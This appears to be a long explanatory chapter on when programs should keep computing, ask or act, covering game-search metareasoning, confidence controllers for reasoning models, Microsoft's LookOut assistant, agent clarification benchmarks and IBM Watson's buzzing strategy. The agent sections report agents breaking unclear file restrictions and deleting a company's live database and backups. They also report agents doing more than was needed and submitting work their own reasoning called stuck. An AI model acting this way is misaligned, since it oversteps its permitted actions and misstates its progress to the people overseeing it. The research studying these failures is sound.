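MGSS2 examined about one position for every 60 that the deeper alpha-beta search did. That is strong evidence that it wasted less search, but eight games are weak evidence of which program played better. If two players were equally good, a given one would win six or more of eight games about one time in seven. Russell also counted positions rather than seconds, so the table leaves out the time MGSS2 spent calculating the value of its own steps. He set the cost of time by adjusting it until the program played at least as well as its opponent, rather than deriving it from a game clock.

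MGSS2 improved on MGSS* by taking smaller steps. MGSS* examined all the replies to a move together, while MGSS2 could examine one, recalculate, and perhaps stop there. It therefore needed an estimate for a move when it had seen only some of the replies. If each unseen reply has probability q of scoring below some level, the probability that at least one of n unseen replies does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

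If each of ten unseen replies has a 10% chance (q) of refuting a move, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. A move may look good against the two replies examined so far while eight others could still refute it, so MGSS2 lowers its estimate of the move.

### Steps that pay off only together

MGSS* values each step as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald showed that this single-step assumption does not hold in general. In the example with replies scoring 0.40 and 0.50, the program skips both positions because examining either one alone could not change its choice. If examining both would raise their scores to 0.70, the rival would be the better move and the program would miss it.

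Suppose that a program's current choice is worth 0.60 and the rival's estimate is 0.40. One step of thinking will change that estimate to either 0.25 or 0.55, with equal chance. From 0.55, another step will change it to either 0.40 or 0.70, again with equal chance. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the final value. A program that looks only one step ahead stops, because the first step would leave the rival below 0.60 either way. A program that plans further ahead takes the first step, then takes the second if the estimate rises to 0.55. The second step has an average gain of 0.05, or 0.04 after the deduction. The whole plan has a value of −0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01, so the single-step program should have continued.

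Hay and colleagues define the problem more rigorously by treating the whole course of thinking as one decision problem. The program's state is the list of results it has computed so far. At each state it can either run another computation, with a penalty of c, or stop and take the action that looks best. The value of a complete policy is the average worth of the action it finally takes, minus c times the average number of computations.

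They proved that whenever the single-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. They also showed that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the gain from perfect information divided by c. In the first example, perfect information about the rival gains 0.05. If c is 0.02 per step, the best policy would average at most 2.5 steps, even if the search were less conclusive than the example assumes.

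This limit applies only to the average. Suppose that one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chance. The program can simulate the uncertain action any number of times. A simulated success followed by a failure leaves the program as uncertain as before, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Longer runs of such pairs are increasingly unlikely, but there is no fixed number of simulations after which the program should always stop.

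Finding the best policy often takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise called the blinkered policy. It can plan any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same action. In the two-step example above, it would find the worthwhile plan because both steps concern the rival. In simulated choices among 25 actions, the blinkered policy did clearly better than every other policy they tested, once the scores included a penalty for computation. The single-step rule soon stopped because no single further result could change its choice.

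For the board game Go, Hay and colleagues used a rougher method. Go programs of the period judged moves by playing out thousands of semi-random games from each position. A popular rule called UCT chose which move to simulate next, using mathematics developed for gamblers choosing among slot machines. A gambler loses money on a bad machine, so the mathematics steers away from options that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the slot-machine mathematics doesn't include a rule for when to stop simulating and act. For the first move in each simulation, Hay and colleagues replaced UCT with a rule based on an upper estimate of the value of more simulations. When that estimate fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns.

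The modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original on a small 9×9 board, when each had 10,000 simulations per move. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage was largest for medium budgets. With very few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations helped little later. The researchers chose the threshold of one in a million through trial matches, because nobody knew how to calculate how much a saved simulation would help in a later position.

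### The cost of deciding whether to think

Calculating the value of a step is itself a computation that takes time. A program could first check whether that calculation is worthwhile, but then it would need to decide whether to run the check. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could pick an amount, choose a method for working one out, think about how to choose the method, and so on.

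The regress makes Good's ideal hard to achieve. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best course of thinking is often harder than the original problem. A chess program that tried to find the ideal set of positions to examine could use up its time before examining any. They note that Good's own proposal for chess was fairly simple and far from optimal.

Some economists and philosophers have tried to solve the regress by proving mathematically that the endless series of decision problems approaches a limit, or that every sufficiently high level leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that people and machines with limited time do not face infinite hierarchies of problems. The results can also be too weak to use. In one analysis by Philippe Mongin, a solution existed only if the method of deliberation always produced the same action, whatever the facts were.

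A more practical reply is to limit the computation spent at the meta level. Each further level of reasoning tends to take much more computation and bring less benefit, so a simple rule at the first or second level may be enough. For instance, a program can choose a sorting method by checking the length of the list, which takes almost no time. Herbert Simon's "satisficing" is a rule that takes people little effort. In Thorstad's example, a traveller looks at hotels one at a time and books the first that costs under $150, lies within five miles of the conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. The traveller avoids calculating what further searching might gain, but may reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and then book a mediocre one for $149.

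A good rule for when to stop thinking has to let some errors through, so one has to judge it by its average results, not by individual mistakes. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, people often think first of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A person who checked every quick answer would avoid this error but would spend a great deal of effort confirming answers that were already right.

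A designer can also do much of the work before the program has to act, when time is less limited. MGSS* used statistics its designers had collected before the game, and Russell calculated the standard probability curves for MGSS2 in advance. During play, the program mainly had to look up numbers and combine them.

In bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's own answer, the designer instead optimizes the program's average performance. V(l, M, E) is the average performance of program l on machine M in environment E, and the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. Suppose program A calculates the value of every step precisely and loses 0.03 per move to the time this takes. Program B uses a rough rule that takes almost no time but loses 0.01 per move through badly chosen steps. B is better, although each of its decisions about what to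 compute may be worse than A's. V already accounts for all the time a program spends on metareasoning, at whatever level, so the program doesn't have to re-evaluate its rule before each move.

This leaves the work of finding a good program to the designer, who does it once for all later decisions. For most real tasks, nobody knows how to find the bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated the method with a model of a mail-sorting facility. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if it can match the best one when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

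### Stopping and retrying in reasoning models

The old question of when to stop also applies to reasoning models, because every page of working they write before answering takes time and money. Ji and colleagues likewise connect Russell and Wefald's work to the methods language models now use to decide whether to try again, look up evidence or abstain.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested whether models adjust their effort to their own confidence. They gave nine models the same 100 problems in text, code and images. Before solving each problem, a model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it felt that it knew the answer (its "feeling of knowing"), and was told not to calculate anything first. After answering, it rated how certain it was that the answer was right (its "judgment of learning"). Both terms come from Nelson and Narens.

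Both ratings generally rose with accuracy, and the rating given after answering usually tracked it more closely. For that rating, AUROC was 0.87 for the open model GPT-OSS, 0.75 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 4. Calibration was much worse. GPT-OSS ranked its answers best of these three, but its calibration error was 0.41, so its stated confidence could not be read as a probability. The researchers required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a calibration error of at most 0.15, and only Sonnet 4.6 met both standards on both ratings.

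The models did not consistently write more when they were less confident. Several open models wrote longer reasoning on the problems where they were most confident. Anthropic's models often wrote less on those problems, which is roughly what a good controller would do, so the paper's title is less accurate for them. This pattern could also arise because hard problems need longer solutions. The rating after answering is weak evidence that confidence controls the length of reasoning, because it comes after the reasoning is finished. Separate evidence suggests that language models use confidence when they decline to answer, but the length of their reasoning is not reliably linked to confidence.

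Cao and colleagues therefore put the decision in a separate program. After each attempt, this controller uses the model's two ratings to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on the 100 problems using a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two classes of examples. If the probability is high enough, the controller accepts the answer. Otherwise it asks the model to try a different approach. It shows the model the earlier answers, the confidence ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not the full reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat a mistake. After up to four attempts, a separate judge picks one of the answers, so the system always gives an answer, even when confidence is still low.

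The researchers tested the controller with Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 new questions from three public benchmarks and compared it with other ways of using extra computation.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticizes and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Program makes the model keep reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
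| Four attempts, another model scores them | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, a model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Confidence controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The controller had the highest accuracy and used little more than half as much computation as always making four attempts. Accuracy rose most on hard programming problems, from 55.0% to 74.6%, and fell slightly on easy ones, from 95.4% to 94.7%.

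The controller is the most accurate of these methods, but whether the extra computation is worth paying for depends on the value of a right answer. Compared with a single attempt, self-criticism costs an extra $0.16 per question and produces about four more right answers per hundred, so each additional right answer costs roughly $4. Moving from self-criticism to the controller costs another $0.33 per question and adds 4.5 right answers per hundred, at about $7 each. If a right answer is worth $2, a single attempt is the best choice. At $5 the best choice is self-criticism, and at $10 it is the controller.

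More attempts did not always help. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems where the model was least confident after its first attempt, but fell from 67% to 64% on those where it was most confident. In the theory, extra computation that uses no time or other resources can't make a choice worse on average if the program makes the best use of the results. Here the judge sometimes chose a wrong attempt over a right one. At least one attempt was right on 62.2% of all the questions, but the final answer was right on only 56.9%.

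How much of the improvement came from using confidence is less certain. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full controller scored 47%, compared with 44% for a single attempt and 45.7% for a controller that retried equally often but at random. The 95% confidence interval for the full system ran from 37% to 57%, so these differences could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the controller's decisions about when to stop were better than random. With a threshold of 0.7, 76.7% of the answers it accepted after one attempt were right, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random.

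A threshold on the probability of being right is still only a proxy for the value of another attempt. A model may have low confidence in its answer because the problem is too hard for it, and trying again will then help little. Cao and colleagues also tried a hand-made score that multiplies the model's confidence before solving by its doubt after answering. The score is highest when confidence is high before solving and low afterward, which is closer to what Russell and Wefald's theory recommends. This rule achieved 42% in the smaller test, again too close to the other results to show which rule is better.

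Confidence was also a poor guide to which attempt to keep. Ratings given after answering varied much more across different problems (standard deviation 0.270) than across attempts at the same problem (typically 0.048). Cao and colleagues therefore hid the ratings from the judge, which had to choose an attempt using only the reasoning and the answers.

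## Assistants that choose between acting, asking and doing nothing

A program that is unsure what a person wants can't always find out through more computation, because the person may not have said. It can ask, but the question interrupts the person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, an assistant for the e-mail and calendar program Outlook that took this interruption into account. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. It used this estimate to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

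To act, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. If it couldn't find an exact time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing. To ask, it used a dialog box or an animated character that recognized spoken replies such as "sure" and "go away". If the user ignored the character, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If LookOut wrongly did nothing, the user could start it by clicking an icon.

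The probability came from a support vector machine trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut kept collecting examples by tracking whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message.

The even split in the training messages could distort the probabilities. Suppose only one message in ten in a real inbox concerns a meeting. A classifier trained on equal numbers starts from even odds, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. From the real starting odds of 1 to 9, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. Without a correction, the program would act far too often. Horvitz reports no calibration figures, so it is unclear how well LookOut's probabilities matched what users wanted.

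### From one threshold to two

Horvitz began with four outcomes, depending on whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. He gave no values, so the ones below are invented. The middle row adds the option of asking.

| What the program does | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
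| Asks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Without the option of asking, the earlier L / (G + L) rule gives a single threshold. Compared with doing nothing, acting does a harm of 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the user doesn't want help and brings a benefit of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 if the user does, so the threshold is

harm / (harm + benefit) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

Asking is usually a compromise. If the user wants help, a question is worse than immediate action because the user has to answer it. If the user doesn't, a question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment. The same formula gives a threshold for each step up in boldness:

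- From doing nothing to asking, the harm is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the benefit is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.
- From asking to acting, the harm is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the benefit is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8.

The program should therefore do nothing when the probability is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. The average values at three probabilities confirm this.

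| Probability that the user wants help | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.89 | **0.94** |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | **0.91** | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Asking helps most at 0.6, the old single threshold, where acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.64 and asking is worth 0.84. If questions annoyed users enough that asking was worth only 0.7 when the user wanted help and 0.5 otherwise, asking would average 0.62 at that point. The program should then never ask and go back to using the single threshold.

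### Moving the thresholds

The utilities depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers that threshold because an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. Missing help is worse for a user in a hurry. If the value of doing nothing when the user wants help falls from 0.4 to 0, the lower threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.11. The upper threshold stays at 0.8 because it depends only on the utilities of asking and acting.

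Questions also disturb a busy user. Suppose the value of asking someone who doesn't want help falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and that of an unwanted action falls from 0.1 to 0. The thresholds for asking and acting become 0.5 and 0.75. The program now does nothing in many cases where it would have asked, but it also acts at a slightly lower probability that the user wants help, because asking has lost some of its advantage over acting.

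If an unwanted action does lasting damage, only the upper threshold rises. For example, with the original table's value for an unwanted action changed to −2.9, which is below the bottom of Horvitz's scale, the program should act only above 0.95. The lower threshold stays at 0.2, so the program should ask in more cases but do nothing in the same cases as before.

Horvitz's main observation of LookOut in use was that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar. His team timed several users and found that this time rose slowly with message length at first, then faster, then levelled off. LookOut used a curve of this shape to decide how long to wait before offering help, and could fit one to an individual user. Horvitz gives no figures for how often users accepted its offers or undid its actions, so it is unclear how well the two thresholds worked.

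The utilities are also hard to obtain. LookOut had default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies utilities. Setting the upper threshold at 0.8 implies that the extra harm of an unwanted action over an unwanted question is four times the harm of having to answer a question before getting wanted help. Few people could say whether four is the right number for them, let alone how it should change when they are busy.

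LookOut's score also covered only one kind of goal. If someone emailed the user to ask for a report by Friday, LookOut could offer the calendar or do nothing, but it could not account for the chance that the user wanted to find the report. Each additional goal would have needed its own training examples and utilities.

### How often software agents ask

Modern agents are language models with tools that let them run code, send messages or change files. They accept almost any goal a user can describe, so their designers don't have to list the goals in advance. But most don't use an explicit probability or threshold to decide when to ask. The model produces a question or a command, and how readily it asks depends on its training and its harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools and the user.

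Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to seek approval.

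Claude Code may ask more questions on complex tasks because it is more uncertain about them, but those tasks also offer more occasions to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

By default, Claude Code also asks permission before each action, however likely the user is to want it. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. If users wanted every action they approved, 0.93 would be above the example's threshold for acting without asking (0.8) but below its threshold for damaging actions (0.95). The true share of wanted actions may be lower, because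 people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests.

Agents did less well in independent tests. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks and ran five models in four harnesses. On average, the agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. Ji, Zhang and colleagues also found that the harness made a difference. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. They suspect that agents ask more when the harness provides a dedicated tool for asking.

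The kind of gap in the instructions matters too. When Huang and colleagues made a restriction ambiguous, such as which files the agent was allowed to read, agents still finished 72.3% of tasks, compared with 77.0% under full instructions. But they obeyed the restrictions in only 46.6% of runs, down from 98.7%, and rarely asked about them. Unlike a missing goal, an unclear restriction doesn't prevent an agent from continuing, so the agent can break a rule and still finish the task.

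### Whether the questions track uncertainty

A good assistant asks when it would otherwise probably guess wrong. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*. A person described one of three colored grids, and a model had to pick it out. They first made each model choose, then repeated the items and told it to ask if it was uncertain.

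GPT-5-mini asked a question on 13% of the items. When it had to choose instead of asking, it was right on 71% of those items, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. The larger of two Qwen models asked on 24% of items, but about equally often at every level of difficulty. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and when a person replied to its questions, its accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. The models were fairly small and the game is much simpler than an agent's work, but the results show that a model that asks often doesn't necessarily ask useful questions.

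*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gave agents an explicit threshold, as LookOut had. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its next action and, from 0 to 1, how incomplete the request was. If it rated incompleteness at 0.5 or more, it had to ask the user for clarification. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because hundreds of shirts are similar or because the user didn't mention a color, and a question is likely to help only in the second case.

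Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, about half of which lacked a necessary detail. He measured F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that concerned an incomplete request) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question). Averaged over the models, F1 was 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, both higher than for two earlier prompting methods. An agent that asked about every request would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. The explicit threshold therefore scored lower on shopping tasks than always asking would, although always asking would bother every user whose request was complete.

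The best threshold also differed between models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1's recall fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88. A stated 0.6 evidently means different things in different models, so an operator would have to tune the threshold for each one. The operator couldn't calculate it from the cost formula, because the stated number isn't a calibrated probability.

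### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong answer usually does harm only when someone relies on it, so the reader has a chance to check it or ask again first. An agent's action takes effect immediately. If the user can reverse it, the mistake may waste only a few minutes, but if not, noticing the error afterward does not help. Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental businesses. An agent working in a test environment reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

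Long tasks increase this risk. If an agent takes twenty irreversible actions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 64%. Later steps may also build on the first mistake before anyone notices it.

The order of actions also matters. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. If they had checked the instructions first, they could have asked the user about the contradiction before cancelling.

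The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but correctly held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have done. They held back no more reliably when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only required a report (61.8%). When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent, so better access to information would not by itself have prevented those failures.

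Ji, Zhang and colleagues varied the stakes more directly by writing 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 system-administration tasks. The versions differed in how clearly they named the target and whether a mistake would be contained or spread to shared systems. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they acted about as often when the stakes were high (64.0% of runs) as when they were low (65.5%). In the LookOut example, a comparable change in stakes should raise the threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.95. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas high stakes indicate danger but no particular fact to ask about.

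When these agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Most of the models were small, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems.

A designer can also set the upper threshold outside the model. Ji, Zhang and colleagues recommend that harnesses require confirmation before irreversible or far-reaching actions, and that the operating system be able to block the most dangerous commands. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking before each of those would add less than one question per hundred actions.

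### Training agents to ask

Some agents fail to ask even when they notice a problem. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a detail only if asked about it. The four models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the details, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control.

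The researchers then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing detail and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% chance of being about a missing detail. A final reward for the share of missing details found lowers this threshold. The designers set the threshold through the rewards, so the model doesn't have to state a probability. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

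*HiL-Bench* penalizes needless questions, but all its tasks have missing details, so it can't show whether an agent avoids asking when an instruction is complete. *CLEAT* (2026) tested a trained agent on both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84.0% of all instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking could differ considerably in how often they judged this correctly.

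Newer models do much better on the tasks with missing details. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, with 79.7% of tasks solved within three attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 77.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the same list, about half the top score. Its score in the original paper was lower, so it is fairer to compare newer models with its score on the current list. Because these tasks are nearly impossible without the missing details, the newer models must be obtaining far more of them. The share of tasks solved doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions the models ask.

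## IBM's Watson and the decision to press the buzzer

When LookOut wrongly did nothing, the user could still click an icon. In a contest, a program that does nothing gives its rivals a chance to score. IBM's Watson, a question-answering program, faced this problem in February 2011, when it played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of the show's best former contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

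Three players compete over a board of clues, each with a dollar value. One player picks a clue, the host reads it aloud, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score. A wrong answer subtracts the same amount and reopens the clue to the other players, who may answer "on the rebound". There are two rounds, with higher values in the second. In Final Jeopardy, which ends the game, each player stakes some or all of their score on one clue.

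Watson had to decide on almost every clue whether to press the buzzer. It had about three seconds on average to find an answer and estimate how likely that answer was to be right.

### From many evidence scores to one confidence

*Building Watson*, by Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), describes how the program did this. Watson had no access to the web during play, so it searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts. The search produced several hundred candidate answers, and a quick first scoring reduced these to about 100. This saved work, as MYCIN's 0.2 cut-off had, but Watson's engineers used past clues to set the threshold. Watson then looked for more evidence about each remaining candidate and ran more than 50 scoring programs on it.

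Each scorer examined a different kind of evidence. One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and Watson found a sentence that said Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counted matching words rated "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally. Another compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence and rated Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a scorer that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes, the right answer.

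Watson combined the scores in two steps. It first multiplied each score x by a weight w and added the results to a fixed offset:

E = offset + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then converted this total into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E)).

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5. As an invented example, suppose there are only two scorers, with a weight of 1 for the word score and 3 for the grammar score, and the offset is −2. Nixon scores 1 on both, so his total is 2 and his confidence is 0.88. Ford scores 1 on words and 0 on grammar, so his total is −1 and his confidence is 0.27. The two confidences add up to more than 1 because the formula is applied to each candidate separately, whereas softmax divides a total of 1 among the options.

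Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that the team trained the system on about 25,000 clues from past games, all with known answers. These produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, or roughly 230 candidates per clue, nearly all of them wrong. Each pair had 550 numerical features, and training chose the weights that best separated the right candidates from the wrong ones. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, but this simple formula consistently worked better.

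MYCIN's formula had treated its rules as independent evidence. Watson's training fitted the weights of all its scorers together, so two scorers that usually agreed did not have to count as separate pieces of evidence. The result was an estimate of the probability that an answer was correct.

Together, the evidence scorers made Watson much more accurate. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the finished program answered 71.1% of 3,508 new clues correctly, compared with 50.0% without all 50 evidence scorers. Removing any single scorer never lowered accuracy by a full percentage point.

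### Precision and the share of questions answered

Accuracy over all clues was a poor measure of how well Watson would play, because Watson could skip clues. Ferrucci and colleagues instead measured "percent answered", which is another name for coverage, and "precision", which is the share of the given answers that are right, or 1 minus the selective risk. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve.

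Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the curve with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all questions right. One has perfect confidence estimation, meaning that all its right answers score higher than all its wrong ones. The other's confidence scores carry no information. If the first system answers only the 50 questions out of 100 on which it is most confident, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong, a precision of 80%. The second system's precision is always 40%, because its most confident answers are no more likely to be right than the rest.

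| Percent answered | Precision with perfect confidence | Precision with uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 40% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

The two systems have the same knowledge, but when each answers half the questions, one makes 10 mistakes and the other 30. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it measures discrimination, not calibration.

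For comparison, the team analyzed the winners of nearly 2,000 past games, who typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered an average of 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right.

IBM's earlier question-answering program, PIQUANT, was far below this level. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, its precision was 47% on the 5% of clues where it was most confident and 13% on all clues. By the end of 2008, the new system reached about 70% precision when answering 70% of clues. In 2010 it reached about 85% precision when answering the same share of clues, which met the team's target of more than 80%. The early version took two hours to answer one question on a single processor, so the engineers spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores to cut the time to 3–5 seconds.

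The comparison with Jennings is biased in favor of Watson, whose 85% accuracy when answering 70% of clues looks close to his record. A human winner's percent answered includes only clues on which the player beat two rivals to the buzzer, and Jennings presumably knew the answers to many others. Watson's curve came from tests in which it could answer any clue it chose.

### Why staying silent has a cost

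Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in its best answer exceeded a threshold, about 50% for most of the game. The L / (G + L) rule gives 50% because a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one gains. But the rule assumes that silence is worth 0, and in *Jeopardy!* an opponent may answer and pull ahead while a silent player's score stays the same.

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, account for this by measuring everything as a change in the player's chance of winning the game. Let G be the increase from a right answer. Let N be the average change if the player stays silent, which is negative because the opponents may score. Early in the game, a wrong answer lowers the player's chance by about G, and the opponents can then try the clue, which changes it by a further N or so. If the player's confidence is c, answering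 is at least as good as silence when

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N.

Collecting the terms in c gives

c ≥ G / (2G − N).

Staying silent hurts Watson, so N is negative and the threshold is below the 0.5 it would be if N were 0. For a $1,000 clue in the first round, the team's simulations gave a G of 3.25 percentage points and an N of −0.86, so the threshold is 3.25 / (6.50 + 0.86) = 0.44.

The earlier cost rule gives the same threshold when each answer is compared with silence. A right answer gains G and also prevents the opponents from scoring, so it is 3.25 + 0.86 = 4.11 points better than silence. A wrong answer is 3.25 points worse than silence, because the opponents get a chance at the clue either way. The threshold is therefore 3.25 / (4.11 + 3.25), or 0.44.

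A player should therefore sometimes answer even when answering lowers their chance of winning on average. The table applies the formula at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Average change from answering | Average change from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.17 points | −0.86 points |
| 50% | −0.43 points | −0.86 points |
| 60% | +0.31 points | −0.86 points |

At 50% confidence, both choices worsen the player's position, but answering worsens it half as much as staying silent. When the team told former contestants during practice games about Watson's 50% threshold, many were surprised that it was so low, and some objected strongly. Tesauro and colleagues suspect that the contestants had correctly noticed that answering at 50% worsens a player's position on average, but had not compared this with staying silent.

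The threshold also depends on the clue. For $200 clues it falls to 0.42, because these are easier and an opponent is more likely to answer correctly if the player doesn't. All these figures come from simulated games among average human contestants, so they are only a rough guide to the best threshold for Watson. Stronger opponents would lower the threshold further, because they would be more likely to answer correctly when the player stayed silent.

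### Why the team kept 50%

The calculations suggested that Watson should buzz at somewhat less than 50% confidence, but the team kept the default threshold of 50%. Tesauro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no analysis showing 50% was the best threshold, though they could show that answering with a true 50% chance of being right was better than staying silent.

They also give two reasons why a lower threshold might have been a mistake. Watson was slightly overconfident near 50%, so answers with that score were right slightly less than half the time. If, for example, a stated 50% really meant 45%, a threshold of 0.50 on Watson's scale would amount to a true threshold of 0.45, close to the 0.44 in the formula. Lowering the setting to 0.44 would then have made Watson answer when its real chance of being right was below the break-even point.

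The other reason is that many of Watson's wrong answers at this level gave away the right one. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of a clue about a university in New Jersey, with only two likely answers. If one player wrongly says Princeton, the next can be fairly sure that it is Rutgers. The formula assumes that opponents do about as well after Watson answers wrongly as they would if it had stayed silent. If a wrong answer helps them, it hurts Watson more than the formula accounts for, and the threshold should be higher.

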